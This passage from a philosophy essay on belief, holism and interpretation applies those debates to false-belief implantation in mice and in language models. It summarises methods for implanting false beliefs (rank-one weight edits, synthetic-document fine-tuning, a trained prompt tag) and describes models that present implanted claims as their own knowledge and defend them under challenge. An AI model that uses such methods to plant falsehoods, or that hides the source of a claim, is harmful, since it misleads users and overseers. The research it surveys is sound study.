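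When two interpretations fit equally well, often we only need more evidence. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. We could see what it does when the owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

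Two interpretations might still survive every such test. Davidson thought that this would be harmless. We can give the same temperature as 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and both are correct. Similarly, two interpreters may assign different meanings to Karl's words and compensate by assigning him different beliefs. Lewis, however, said that if anyone showed him two perfect solutions that differed substantially in what Karl believed, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the rules for interpreting people.

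Dennett's position in "Real Patterns" is more radical than either. Two sisters who have known their brother all his life might disagree about what he believes. One says that he believes his job is safe but is a worrier. The other says that he believes he is about to lose it and is putting on a brave face. They make different predictions and are wrong about equally often, though on different days. Dennett holds that there might be no further fact about which sister is right. The brother's own opinion wouldn't necessarily settle it, because each sister can explain why he would say what he does. A representationalist would insist that which sister is right depends on what he has stored. An interpretationist who found that hard to give up could follow Lewis and require the best interpretation to fit facts about the brother's brain too, but then what he believes would no longer depend on his behaviour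 alone.

Smith and colleagues find a milder form of the problem in everyday life. Suppose you arrive at the office without your keycard and say that you left it at home. Many propositions could describe your belief, such as that you left it on the bed, in the bedroom, in a cupboard, on some flat surface, or in your coat pocket. Smith and colleagues doubt that there is a deeper truth about exactly which one you believe.

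Part of this is ordinary vagueness. You can definitely believe that the card is at home while having no view about the bed, just as Mara can believe that the shop is shut without a view on who locked up. We could also narrow down what you believe by seeing where you look first, or whether you are surprised to find the card in the kitchen. Smith and colleagues accept that such tests can distinguish some beliefs from others. But they claim that something will probably remain undecided after all the tests, because several descriptions would lead us to expect the same behaviour in every situation we care about.

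Looking inside your head might not decide it either. *Back from the Drawing Board* discusses people who look at a bar that is red at the top and green at the bottom, with the join hidden in the eye's blind spot. They see a complete bar but can't say where the colour changes. Dennett suggests that the brain may have concluded only that there is one bar with a red top and a green bottom, without settling where the boundary is. There would then be no fact about where the brain represents the boundary, just as there is no fact about whether Shakespeare's Falstaff had a sister. Any inner representation you have of where your keycard is may also leave such details unsettled.

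## Whether one belief or preference must come with many others

An interpreter who credits Mara with wanting milk also has to credit her with some belief about where to get it, and Lewis's functionalism defines belief and desire together. Neither point settles how much else must be in Mara's mind for her to believe that the shop shuts at six. Holists about attitudes think that having one attitude, or that attitude's having the content it has, depends on having many others. Atomists think that a belief's content doesn't depend on the believer's other beliefs, so in principle a belief could occur alone.

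### What comes with a preference

Suppose that Mara prefers tea to coffee. If she believes that both are in the cupboard, she makes tea. If she thinks the tea has run out, she goes to buy some. She expects it to taste a certain way, and if her doctor told her that it was causing her headaches, she might switch to coffee. The interconnectedness argument generalises from cases like this:

1. To prefer A to B is, among other things, to tend to choose A when one believes that both are available, to take steps that one believes will lead to A, to expect certain results from getting A, and to reconsider on learning more about A or B.
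2. Nobody could have these tendencies without beliefs about what is available, what leads to what, and what A and B are like.
3. So no state of a creature that lacked those beliefs and tendencies would be a preference for A over B.
4. Anyone who prefers A to B therefore has many other attitudes too.

Representationalists may say that the tendencies in premise 1 are effects of the preference and not part of it. But Fodor, himself a representationalist, held that a sentence is in a person's desire box only if it combines with their beliefs in the right way to cause actions, so he could accept something close to the premise.

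Premise 2 is more doubtful. Mara can be disposed to choose tea when she believes there is some, without believing now that there is any. For most of the list, she only needs to be *able* to form the relevant beliefs. The exception is her expectations about tea. If she had no idea what tea was like or what people did with it, it would be hard to say why her preference was for tea and not for something else. The argument therefore makes a good case that a preference must be able to combine with many other attitudes, but a weaker case that the person must already have many of them.

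Premise 3 is plausible for a creature that lacks nearly everything on the list, but not for one that lacks only one item. For example, a paralysed man can prefer tea even though he can't put the kettle on.

### Two reasons to carry an umbrella

The connection between belief and preference is easiest to see with numbers. Let p be how likely someone thinks it is to rain, L how much she would mind getting wet, and c how much of a nuisance it is to carry an umbrella. If she weighs these up sensibly, she carries the umbrella when

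p × L > c.

Ines thinks the chance of rain is 0.6 and would mind a soaking only moderately, so L, the badness of a soaking, is 5 for her. Omar thinks the chance is 0.3, but he is wearing a suede jacket, so L is 10 for him. The nuisance of carrying an umbrella, c, is 2 for both. They both carry umbrellas because 0.6 × 5 and 0.3 × 10 both equal 3, which is more than 2. Giving them heavier umbrellas would not help us tell them apart, because each would carry any umbrella whose nuisance was less than 3 and leave behind any whose nuisance was more.

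An even-money bet on rain does distinguish Ines from Omar. If they win one unit when it rains and lose one when it doesn't, the bet is worth p − (1 − p) on average, where p is how likely they think rain is. That is 0.2 to Ines, who accepts, and −0.4 to Omar, who refuses. By varying the odds, we could find out exactly how likely each thinks rain is, and then work out from their umbrella choices how much each would mind getting wet.

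New information could also make them behave differently. Suppose they both hear a forecast that is twice as likely to come before a wet day as before a dry one. If they revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, Ines's p rises to 0.75 and Omar's to about 0.46. Multiplying by L gives 3.75 for Ines and about 4.6 for Omar. If the nuisance of carrying an umbrella is 4, neither would have taken one before the forecast, but now Omar does and Ines doesn't.

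But we can infer what they believe from the bet only if we are right about what they want. Suppose that Omar takes taxis on wet days, so that winning the bet would be worth three units to him, while losing it would still be worth minus one. The bet is now worth 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2 to him, the same as for Ines, so he accepts it too. If Ines disapproved of gambling, she might refuse a bet that she expected to win. We could test these possibilities with further choices, but each test would again depend on both the person's beliefs and preferences. We can therefore attribute beliefs and preferences only together.

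Even if we can only attribute beliefs and preferences together, it doesn't follow that they can only exist together. Astronomers may have to work out the masses of two stars from the way they circle each other, but either star could have had the same mass without the other. Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, argues that we have to judge a theory of someone's mind as a whole because we have to judge any theory that way, including a theory of comets. This doesn't show that the contents of thoughts depend on each other. Ludwig adds that we can't say what a person will do without knowing all her attitudes, since one more might always change the result, but that this doesn't limit which attitudes she can have at once. Interpretationists may resist the comparison with stars, because they think the best interpretation makes it true that someone has a belief. Others need a further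 argument to show that beliefs and preferences can only exist together.

### The dog and the oak tree

Davidson argues in *Rational Animals* that the attitudes themselves come only "as a matched set". He starts with a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog is chasing a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple instead. The dog doesn't notice and stands barking up at the oak. Malcolm thinks we would be right to say the dog believes the cat went up the oak.

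Davidson asks whether a dog said to believe that a cat went up an oak also believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, when the oak is that tree. Such changes of wording matter when we attribute beliefs to people. Mara may believe that the corner shop shuts at six without believing that the oldest shop in town does, even if they are the same shop. Davidson says it is hard even to make sense of the question about the dog.

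One could reply that the dog has a belief about that particular tree, however we describe it. Davidson answers that the dog must still pick the tree out somehow. If the dog thinks of it *as a tree*, it presumably has some general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, have leaves or needles, and burn. He says there is "no fixed list" of things that someone with the concept of a tree must believe, but without many such beliefs we would have no reason to say that a belief was about a tree.

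Other beliefs are also part of the background. To believe that the cat went up the oak, one needs general beliefs, such as that cats can climb, and particular ones, such as that the cat one saw a moment ago is still nearby. One also needs some logic. If somebody said the cat was up the oak but drew none of the usual conclusions, such as that it wasn't on the ground, we would doubt that he believed what he said. Davidson thinks that hoping or fearing that the cat is up the tree, or wondering whether it is, requires the same background. He allows that people are often irrational, but holds that they can be so only if most of their thinking is coherent.

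The argument is more convincing about what the concept of a tree requires than about whether the dog has beliefs. If the dog has no beliefs about growth or soil, we may be wrong to use the word "tree" to describe what it thinks. But it might still take the thing in front of it to be something a cat can climb, and we could look for the consequences. For example, it might circle the trunk, keep looking up, and run to the maple if it saw the cat there. Such a belief would have some connections, though fewer than Mara's belief about the shop.

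Davidson goes further and argues that only creatures with language have beliefs. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, then empty the pocket and find nothing. To be surprised, and not merely startled, you have to notice that what you believed was false. That requires a concept of belief, and Davidson thinks a creature can get this concept only through language. He concedes that his reasoning "can be challenged at several points". One could object that when the dog sees the cat in the maple, it needs only to replace one belief with another, without thinking about its earlier belief. Someone who rejects the claim about language can still accept that a belief about a tree requires other beliefs.

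### The brother in Cleveland

In *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, Dennett imagines a neurosurgeon who can write sentences in the brain's own code. The surgeon writes into your brain that you have an older brother living in Cleveland. When you wake up, he asks whether you have any siblings, and you mention your brother in Cleveland. He then asks your brother's name.

Dennett imagines that a surgeon tries to give you, an only child, the belief that you have an older brother in Cleveland. You might start making up details, saying that his name is Alfonso and that he drives a taxi and lives in the suburbs with his wife and two children. Dennett says that in this case the surgeon has given you something that generates many beliefs. Or you might wonder why you said you had a brother, since you are an only child. The supposed belief disappears as soon as you reflect on it, and Dennett concludes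 that it was never a belief. You might also say calmly that you are an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. We would then think that something in your brain made you parrot a sentence.

A representationalist could dispute Dennett's description of the second outcome and say that you did believe the sentence for a few seconds, until the rest of what you knew led you to reject it. People do sometimes believe things briefly, as when they wake up in a hotel and think they are at home. But this reply assumes that you understood the sentence well enough to see that it conflicted with your being an only child. The person who calmly goes on saying both things is a better example for Dennett, because the sentence affects only what that person says.

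The made-up details about Alfonso are not essential. Imagine that an adopted woman learns from a letter that she has an older brother in Cleveland. She doesn't know his name, job or appearance, but nobody would doubt that she believes she has a brother. She can explain why she knows so little, she could start looking for him, and she would be astonished to hear that he was younger than she was. Her new belief fits with her existing beliefs about families, ages and places. Researchers have since tried to implant beliefs in real brains and in language models, but the thought experiment concerns what we ought to say about such a case once we know all the facts.

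### Mrs T

The problem with the surgeon's sentence is that it conflicts with many of your other beliefs. In the case Stich (1983) describes in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, the other beliefs are gone. Mrs T, a real woman whose history he simplifies a little, worked for his family when he was a child. The assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her deeply as a young woman, and in her sixties she still liked to explain how it had affected politics at the time. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. At first she forgot where she had left her knitting. Later she couldn't recall what the president did or who George Washington was.

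Stich asked her a few weeks before she died what had happened to McKinley, and she said that he had been assassinated. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead. She didn't know what an assassination was, or whether people who are assassinated die. She no longer remembered what dying was, and couldn't say whether she had died herself. When Stich asked again about McKinley, she repeated that he had been assassinated.

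Nearly everyone Stich asked thought that by then Mrs T didn't believe McKinley had been assassinated. This is awkward for theories that identify a belief by what an inner sentence *would* do in combination with others. Suppose that Mrs T could reason as well as ever, and that her illness had only erased other sentences from her belief box, leaving the one about McKinley. If someone put back a sentence meaning that assassinated people die, the McKinley sentence would again lead her to conclude that he was dead. It would still have the same effects in combination with other sentences, so these theories imply that she still has the belief.

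The case bears on the doubtful step in the interconnectedness argument. If Mrs T really lacks the belief, then having a belief requires some other attitudes to be present, not just that the belief could combine with them.

Stich thinks the same is true of less extreme cases. His eight-year-old son could say that E = mc², and the state behind the boy's words might have worked just like a physicist's if the boy had known more physics. Stich was still strongly inclined to say that the boy and the physicist had different beliefs. He also imagines future scientists whose views about hydrogen differ radically from ours but who agree that the *Hindenburg* exploded because it was full of hydrogen. When he asked people whether these scientists shared our belief about the airship, most of those without a philosophical theory to defend felt that the answer was yes and no.

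Such intuitions are not very firm evidence. Stich himself warns that people's judgments about these cases change with how the question is asked, and Hewson reports empirical findings that count against Stich's broader account of the everyday concept of belief. We might also credit Stich's son with a belief about energy and mass because he uses the words as physicists do and would let them correct him. But Mrs T's case is clearer, because she had lost nearly everything that once made her answer more than remembered words.

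### Some others, or these others?

Fodor and Lepore argued against holism in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). One of their points concerns two claims that are easy to confuse:

- Necessarily, if someone believes p, there is some other proposition that she believes.
- There is some other proposition q such that, necessarily, if someone believes p, she believes q.

It may be impossible to believe that you have a brother in Cleveland without believing other things, although you could do without any one of them. Similarly, a committee may need seven of its twelve members present in order to meet, without needing any particular one. Davidson's argument supports only the weaker claim that a belief requires some other beliefs, not any particular ones, since he says himself that there is no fixed list.

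The weaker claim requires too little. Mrs T presumably still had some other beliefs, about her chair or her lunch, but these didn't help her believe that McKinley was assassinated. Her case suggests that a belief must come with enough relevant others. This condition is stronger than "some others" but doesn't require "these particular others".

Fodor and Lepore thought it mattered a great deal whether believing p requires particular other beliefs, because those beliefs would then seem to help make p the belief it is. Yen's *Non-holistic Meaning Anatomism and the No-Principled-Basis Consideration* discusses their argument that once we let some of a word's connections contribute to its meaning, we have no good reason to leave out the rest. On this argument, Mara's concept of a shop would depend on everything she believes about shops, then on everything she believes about money and doors, and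 eventually on all her beliefs.

Ludwig defines this extreme view as the claim that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all her other thoughts of the same kind. It follows that two people can share one thought only if they share them all. On this view, when Mara learned that the shop had started selling batteries, all her beliefs became different beliefs, including the one about when it shut. Ludwig doubts that anyone has ever seriously held such a view, and argues that it contradicts itself.

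The consequences would be severe even if the view were consistent. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, gives the example of someone who infers from a snake's rattling that it is dangerous. If you don't make this inference, on the extreme view you mean something different by "snake", "rattling" and "dangerous", so when you deny that rattling snakes are dangerous you are not denying what he asserts. Neither of you could change your mind about it, because the claim you later rejected would not be the one you had accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) adds that psychology would have no generalisations about what thirsty people do when they believe there is water in front of them, since no two people would share that belief.

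Fodor and Lepore had another objection, about how meanings combine. The meaning of "rattling snake" should depend on the meanings of "rattling" and "snake". But you can infer danger from "rattling snake" and not from either word alone, so they concluded that a phrase's meaning can't include all the inferences people draw from it. Block, who defends the view that meaning is inferential role, replies that the role of "snake" can include the inference to "dangerous if rattling", so the role of the phrase does depend on the roles of its words. Anyone who objects that this inference isn't part of what "snake" means is assuming that holism is false. This objection is easier to answer than the problem of disagreement. Block's reply seems to work, although he accepts that it doesn't explain how people actually put thoughts together from their parts.

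### A common core

One way to avoid the problem is to say that only a small core of connections matters. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* gives the example that "chase" might mean *try to catch*. Two people could then disagree about nearly everything else to do with chasing and still have the same concept. The approach fits the case of Mrs T, who has lost the link between being assassinated and being dead, because that link is a good candidate for the core.

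To say which connections belong to the core, we seem to need a distinction between what is true because of what words mean and what is true because of how the world is. W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that there is no sharp distinction between the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have become more hopeful about reviving one, but they still disagree. Block points out that even if they succeed, a core of traditional definitions may contain too little. By definition, cats are animals and grown-up kittens, and dogs are animals and grown-up puppies. If we don't already know what "kitten" and "puppy" mean, we can't work out from these definitions which word is for the animals that bark. We could if we added "Dogs bark", but that isn't true by definition. So the proposal works better for words like "chase" and "assassinate" than for words like "cat" and "dog".

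### Sharing a belief by degrees

Other holists accept that people rarely have exactly the same beliefs, but say their beliefs are similar enough for ordinary purposes. For example, Mara and her neighbour differ about many things but can still arrange to meet before the shop shuts.

However, similarity can't simply replace sameness. Suppose we counted two people as sharing a belief when at least eight of its ten main connections were the same for both. Mara might match her neighbour on eight, and her neighbour might match the shopkeeper on eight, while Mara matched the shopkeeper on only six. Mara would then share the belief with her neighbour, and her neighbour would share it with the shopkeeper, but Mara and the shopkeeper wouldn't share it. It would be better to say only how similar the beliefs are.

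Fodor and Lepore's more serious objection was that we can't count matching connections unless we know that Mara and her neighbour both connect the shop with, say, milk. If nobody shares any beliefs, they don't have the same concept of milk, so we can't start counting. Holists can answer by matching beliefs according to what would make them true. Mara and her neighbour may have different ideas about milk and still be thinking about the same stuff. This answer borrows Putnam's point about Twin Earth, and it works only if something makes a belief's inner connections match what it is about. Fodor and Lepore asked why something couldn't play the same part in a person's thinking as "water" yet refer to the number four.

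The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami suggested that we look only at the beliefs that matter in a given situation. If someone offers you sugar for your coffee, it matters that you both believe sugar is sweet, but not what either of you believes about the history of plantations. This explains a good deal of everyday communication. It is less helpful when people disagree, because then they differ on at least one belief that matters.

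Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, questions whether holism leads to these problems. Even if what someone means depends on all of her beliefs, it needn't change whenever one of them does. If an election with 1,000 voters ends 600 to 400, the result depends on every vote, but one person could have voted differently without changing the winner. In the same way, Mara's belief about batteries might count towards what she means by "shop", although she would have meant the same without it. Strong holism has its strange consequences only if we also assume that every difference in a person's beliefs makes a difference to what she means.

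Jackman's proposal seems the most promising of the middle positions. It fits the woman with the letter, who lacks many of the usual beliefs about a brother but has plenty of others to make up for them. It also fits Mrs T, who lost one connection after another until too few were left. There was probably no precise day on which she stopped believing that McKinley had been assassinated, just as there is no precise day on which someone goes bald. We would still need to know how beliefs add up to a meaning and how much each of them counts.

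An atomist can explain Mrs T's case differently. On Fodor's view, a symbol gets its meaning from what triggers it. Mrs T has forgotten so much that even seeing an assassination might not make her think of the word, so her inner symbol may have lost its link with assassinations and therefore its meaning. On this account, her other beliefs were needed to maintain the link but were not part of what the symbol meant. The atomist and the moderate holist can therefore agree that people need many beliefs to have a belief about assassination, but disagree about why.

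### Needing company and being stored separately

Dennett's case of the brother in Cleveland shows at most that writing one sentence into a brain is not enough to give someone a belief. Dennett also concludes from it that the brain can't store beliefs like sentences in a library, because beliefs come in systems. The case doesn't establish this. The surgeon might have succeeded by writing five hundred sentences, about the brother's birth, your parents' silence and a visit to Ohio, and by erasing the one that said you were an only child. Each belief could then have had its own sentence.

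Ludwig's example explaining Fodor and Lepore's terminology shows how this is possible. A mark counts as a letter only if it belongs to an alphabet, so there couldn't be a single letter with no others. Yet a printer can keep each letter in a separate compartment and take out an E without disturbing the rest. Mara's beliefs might be like this. A particular state in her brain might be the record that the shop shuts at six, even though it wouldn't record anything if she knew nothing about shops or times.

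Her beliefs might also be stored together, with the same connections in her brain holding what she knows about the shop, the bakery and the post office, and no part reserved for the corner shop's closing time. She would still act and reason just as she does now. The interconnectedness argument applies equally in both cases, because its premises are about what she believes and tends to do. To find out whether the connections between her beliefs correspond to connections between parts of her brain, we would have to look at the brain.

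## What happens when a single belief is implanted in a brain or a language model

Dennett imagined a surgeon who implants the belief "I have a brother in Cleveland" in an only child's brain. Nobody can do this, but neuroscientists have made mice fear a place where nothing bad ever happened to them, and AI researchers now train language models to accept false claims. These experiments test whether changing one inner state can add one belief.

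### Mice that feared the wrong box

Steve Ramirez and colleagues did the mouse experiment in 2013, and Science in the Classroom's *Implanting false memories* reprints their paper with notes. They engineered mice so that brain cells active at a chosen time would later respond to light. The cells were in the dentate gyrus, part of a region involved in memory called the hippocampus. The experiment had three steps:

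1. A mouse explored box A, and the cells that were active there became sensitive to light. The researchers then put a drug in its food that stopped any more cells from changing.
2. The next day, they put the mouse in box B and gave it shocks to the feet while shining light on the cells from box A.
3. Over the following two days, they tested the mice in box A and in an unfamiliar box, C, with the light off.

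The mice froze in box A, a sign of fear, although they had never been shocked there. In box C they froze no more than usual. Mice that got the shocks without the light did not freeze in A, and when the researchers instead labelled cells that were active in box C, the mice feared C and not A. Other mice, given a choice of two chambers, avoided the one where the researchers had labelled the cells they reactivated during the shocks.

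The procedure failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. The sets of cells activated by boxes A and C overlapped by about 1 per cent in the dentate gyrus but by 30 per cent in CA1. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that CA1 may distinguish places more by when cells fire than by which cells fire. If so, switching on a set of cells there would not bring back the memory of a particular box.

Each mouse had formed its own memory of box A, and the shocks in box B were real. On Ramirez and colleagues' account, the light made the mouse recall box A during the shocks, so it came to associate the box with the shocks. The researchers did not write the content "box A is dangerous" into its brain. This association may be less than a belief that box A was dangerous, though it is natural to describe it that way. A link between box A and fear would explain everything the mice did, and none of the tests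 required a mouse to combine the danger of the box with something else it knew. In Reverberi's experiment with numbers, by contrast, people responded in a way that a mere link between "3" and "8" could not explain.

Freezing is also hard to interpret. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* points out that a mouse that freezes when the light comes on may be remembering a shock, but it may just feel afraid, or have stopped because of an odd sensation. An odd sensation from the light can't explain why the mice froze in box A, since the light was off, but they might have felt afraid there without remembering anything. Denny, Lebois and Ramirez (2017) begin *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* by cautioning that researchers have not found the whole physical trace of any memory.

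More recent work suggests that what a group of cells does depends on what the animal has learned. Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, labelled cells in CA1 that were active at particular moments while mice learned to fear a box. The next day, in a neutral box, the mice froze when the researchers reactivated cells that had been active during the shock, but not when they reactivated cells that had been active before it. Other mice got the shock as soon as they entered the box, which left them too little time to connect the two. Reactivating their shock cells did not make them freeze. So the shock cells produced fear only in mice that had learned to connect the box with the shock. Holists expect this kind of dependence, although a link between a box and a shock involves far less than Mara's belief about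 the shop.

### Editing one fact

With a language model, researchers can change the weights directly. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a method called ROME, which treats part of a network as a memory that returns a value when given a key. For example, the key might be the activations that the name "France" produces, and the value an output that leads the model to say that the capital is Paris. Suppose we want it to say "Rome". Let W be the table of weights, k the key and v the new value. Leaving out some refinements, the edit is

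W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

The new weights turn k into exactly v. They don't change the response to activations perpendicular to k, but they partly change the response to activations that extend a little along k. Mathematicians call this a rank-one change, because the matrix added to W is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. A later method, MEMIT, spreads such changes over several layers.

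An edited model may say "Rome" when asked for the capital of France and still direct a tourist who wants to see the French capital to Paris. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for the further changes that an edit should cause, and found that prominent editing methods often failed to produce these changes. One reason, suggested by the formula, is that an edit spreads to activations that resemble the key, and logically related questions don't necessarily produce similar activations. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) reports that how well an edit spreads from one fact to another is related to whether learning the two facts would push the model's weights in similar directions.

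Researchers have improved these methods without removing the problem. *Factual Access States* reports that edits that work on the original prompt can fail when people ask natural questions, when the model answers freely, or after further edits. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) looks for facts that stay hidden in a model after an edit. If the old fact remains, the edited model resembles someone who says she has a brother in Cleveland but still knows she is an only child.

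A single false claim also doesn't settle what else should change, and better engineering would not remove this difficulty. For example, the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law doesn't determine whether a year would still be the same length. One would have to say much more about this imaginary world before there was a right answer.

### Training a model on an invented world

Synthetic document fine-tuning deals with this by also inventing a world that fits the implanted claim. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the false claim that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers first write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. A language model then writes about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers fine-tune the target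 model on these documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the target model tends to bring up the claim when nobody has asked about it.

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with putting the claim in the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts, and with AlphaEdit, a newer relative of ROME, for which they broke the description into single-sentence edits. They implanted 24 false claims, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025. Others were about earlier events, or were subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The rest were blatantly false, like the inverse cube law. They then used three measures of how deeply the model believed each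 claim.

To test whether the false claim carried over to related tasks, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether the answers fitted the false claim or the true one. Prompting and document training both did well, except when the falsehood was blatant and the task practical. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often conveying only one aspect of a claim.

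Slocum and colleagues also tested whether models would keep an implanted claim when challenged. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a passage that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model, though they again gave up blatant falsehoods more easily. In a different model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words), had almost no effect, and the model changed sides while reasoning in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. These results are weaker evidence of conviction than they seem because, as Slocum and colleagues note, training may not have taught models to question what they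 take to be true.

**Likeness to ordinary knowledge.** After either prompting or document training, a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then tried a harder test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 true claims and 20 false ones, and trained new probes to tell falsehoods, including implanted ones, from truths. These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods when each was tested on a claim it had not seen. With document training, however, the probes missed all the implanted falsehoods about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

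Plausibility made a large difference throughout. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in success on most measures. Claims usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and blatant falsehoods needed more. The best results are therefore the least surprising. If a model has never read about Indonesia's application, the new claim has little to displace, and the unmodified model often favoured the false version anyway.

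In one of the failures, a model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. A dispositionalist would count this model as an in-between case, like Juliet.

### Believing or playing along

A model could also pass many of these tests by pretending. When Slocum and colleagues instructed a model to pretend that a claim was true, it did well on open and multiple-choice questions. It did poorly when they also told it to examine its own reasoning, while models trained on documents still did well. So the trained models were not doing quite the same thing as the pretending model, but training might still have taught them a more persistent kind of role-play.

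In one variation of the training, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened the model's belief only in the blatant falsehoods. In another, the researchers trained the model on conversations in which it was told to pretend the claim was true. Once they removed the instruction to pretend, it no longer acted as though it believed the claim. Evidently, what a model learns while pretending doesn't carry over to its ordinary answers.

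For many models, however, the ordinary answers also come from a character, a helpful assistant with a name. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training Qwen3-32B on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain claim, even though the claim is false. The model then acted to a moderate extent as though the claim were true, but much less when doing so would harm the user. Part of its behaviour may therefore have come from predicting what Qwen3 would do rather than from accepting the claim.

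The harmful cases suggest a test for whether a model believes an implanted claim or is only role-playing. An actor playing a man who thinks a poison is medicine won't give real poison to a real child. So if a model acts on the claim even when this conflicts with a goal it normally pursues, such as keeping users safe, mere role-play becomes less likely. The test can give false results in both directions, because models sometimes do harmful things in character, and a model might refuse because the harmful claim was too implausible to implant. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers who fine-tune models to study deception have much the same problem working out those models' beliefs and motives as they would with any other model.

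We can at least say how a believer's other opinions should shift. *What happens when you train models on false facts* gives the example of implanting the claim, R, that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024. This should make it more likely that schools updated their science curricula in 2025, B, without making it certain:

P(B) < P(B | R) < 1.

The model should also become less confident that schools did not change their curricula, and its belief about how long sloths can hold their breath should stay the same. A model that had only become more likely to agree with every statement would fail the test.

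### How small can the change be?

Slocum and colleagues varied the number of different prompts they used to generate documents, while keeping the number of documents at 40,000. When all the documents were paraphrases of a single description, the model did about as well on direct questions, but the claim spread much less to related topics. Document training thus creates a wide pattern of behaviour partly by covering a wide range of situations. It is more like the surgeon adding details about the brother's taxi, the brother's wife and your parents' silence than writing only the one sentence about a brother.

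Yet the resulting change in the weights can be very simple. The researchers usually trained with rank-64 additions to the weights. When they restricted these to rank one, the mathematical form of a ROME edit, the claim took hold poorly after a single pass through the documents but strongly after ten. A wide pattern of dispositions therefore needn't have a complicated cause, although such additions normally sit at many points in a network. Knowing that two changes are equally simple also doesn't help much in deciding which of them amounts to a belief.

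Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, came closer to implanting a belief by adding a sentence to the prompt. They trained a single model on documents about thousands of false claims, and before each document they put the claim it assumed inside a special tag. After training, they put new claims in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims, and to 0.86 after 10,000.

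The tag works much like Fodor's belief box. Once training has set up the rest of the system to use whatever the tag contains, a new sentence there can affect debugging, advice and estimates without any change to the weights. Representationalists can fairly cite this as a case in which one distinct item determines whether the system accepts a claim. But before this training, when the model went along with a claim in the tag, it almost always said where the claim came from. After training, it often presented such a claim as its own knowledge, so that effect depends on how the rest of the system treats the sentence. The acceptance was also shallower than after training on documents about a single claim, since the model more often backed down when a user insisted that it was wrong.

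As a side effect, training on a single claim left models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as an imaginary Ondari River, while the model with the tag kept most of this ability. The training was meant to add one belief, but it also disturbed judgments about unrelated things. Training on thousands of documents about things that never happened might make any model worse at telling real from invented, even if the beliefs aren't logically connected.

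Sutradhar and Roger use "belief" to mean that the model behaves as if it believes something. They warn that behaviour alone can't distinguish believing a claim from going along with the prompt, especially after they had rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag. They therefore used the Anthropic method that identifies what a model is poised to say, and looked inside the model for signs of words such as "false" and "wrong". When the tag contained a false claim, the original model showed many such signs, while the trained model showed about as few as it did for true claims.

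This is useful evidence against pretence, but the verdict still depends on behaviour. In Slocum and colleagues' work, the ordinary probe classified prompted claims as true, yet the models abandoned those claims under pressure, and the researchers concluded that the models had not really believed them. The stricter probes could pick out many claims that document-trained models defended, but the researchers warned that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief. It might reflect a quirk of the training documents, which used words like "surprising" unusually often. Representationalists can attribute this reliance on behaviour to crude probes. But until an internal measure is reliable enough to outweigh such a wide range of behaviour, a successful implant will not show that the belief is the inner state rather than the pattern of behaviour it produces.

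## Whether the connections between attitudes have a counterpart inside

When Mara reads on a new sign that the corner shop now stays open until seven, she tells her neighbour the new closing time, leaves later to buy milk, and tells her son that he can stop there after football. It would be an odd coincidence if each of these had changed separately, so it is natural to think they have a common cause inside her. Document training offers some support, since a very simple change to a model's weights can alter its answers, code and estimates together. But people also speak of a single belief or preference when the behaviour has many causes, none of which has that content.

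### A queen that comes out early

Dennett gave an example in his 1970s review of Fodor's book on the language of thought. The designer of a chess program had told him that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The rival program contained many explicit representations, but none of them meant that it should get its queen out early.

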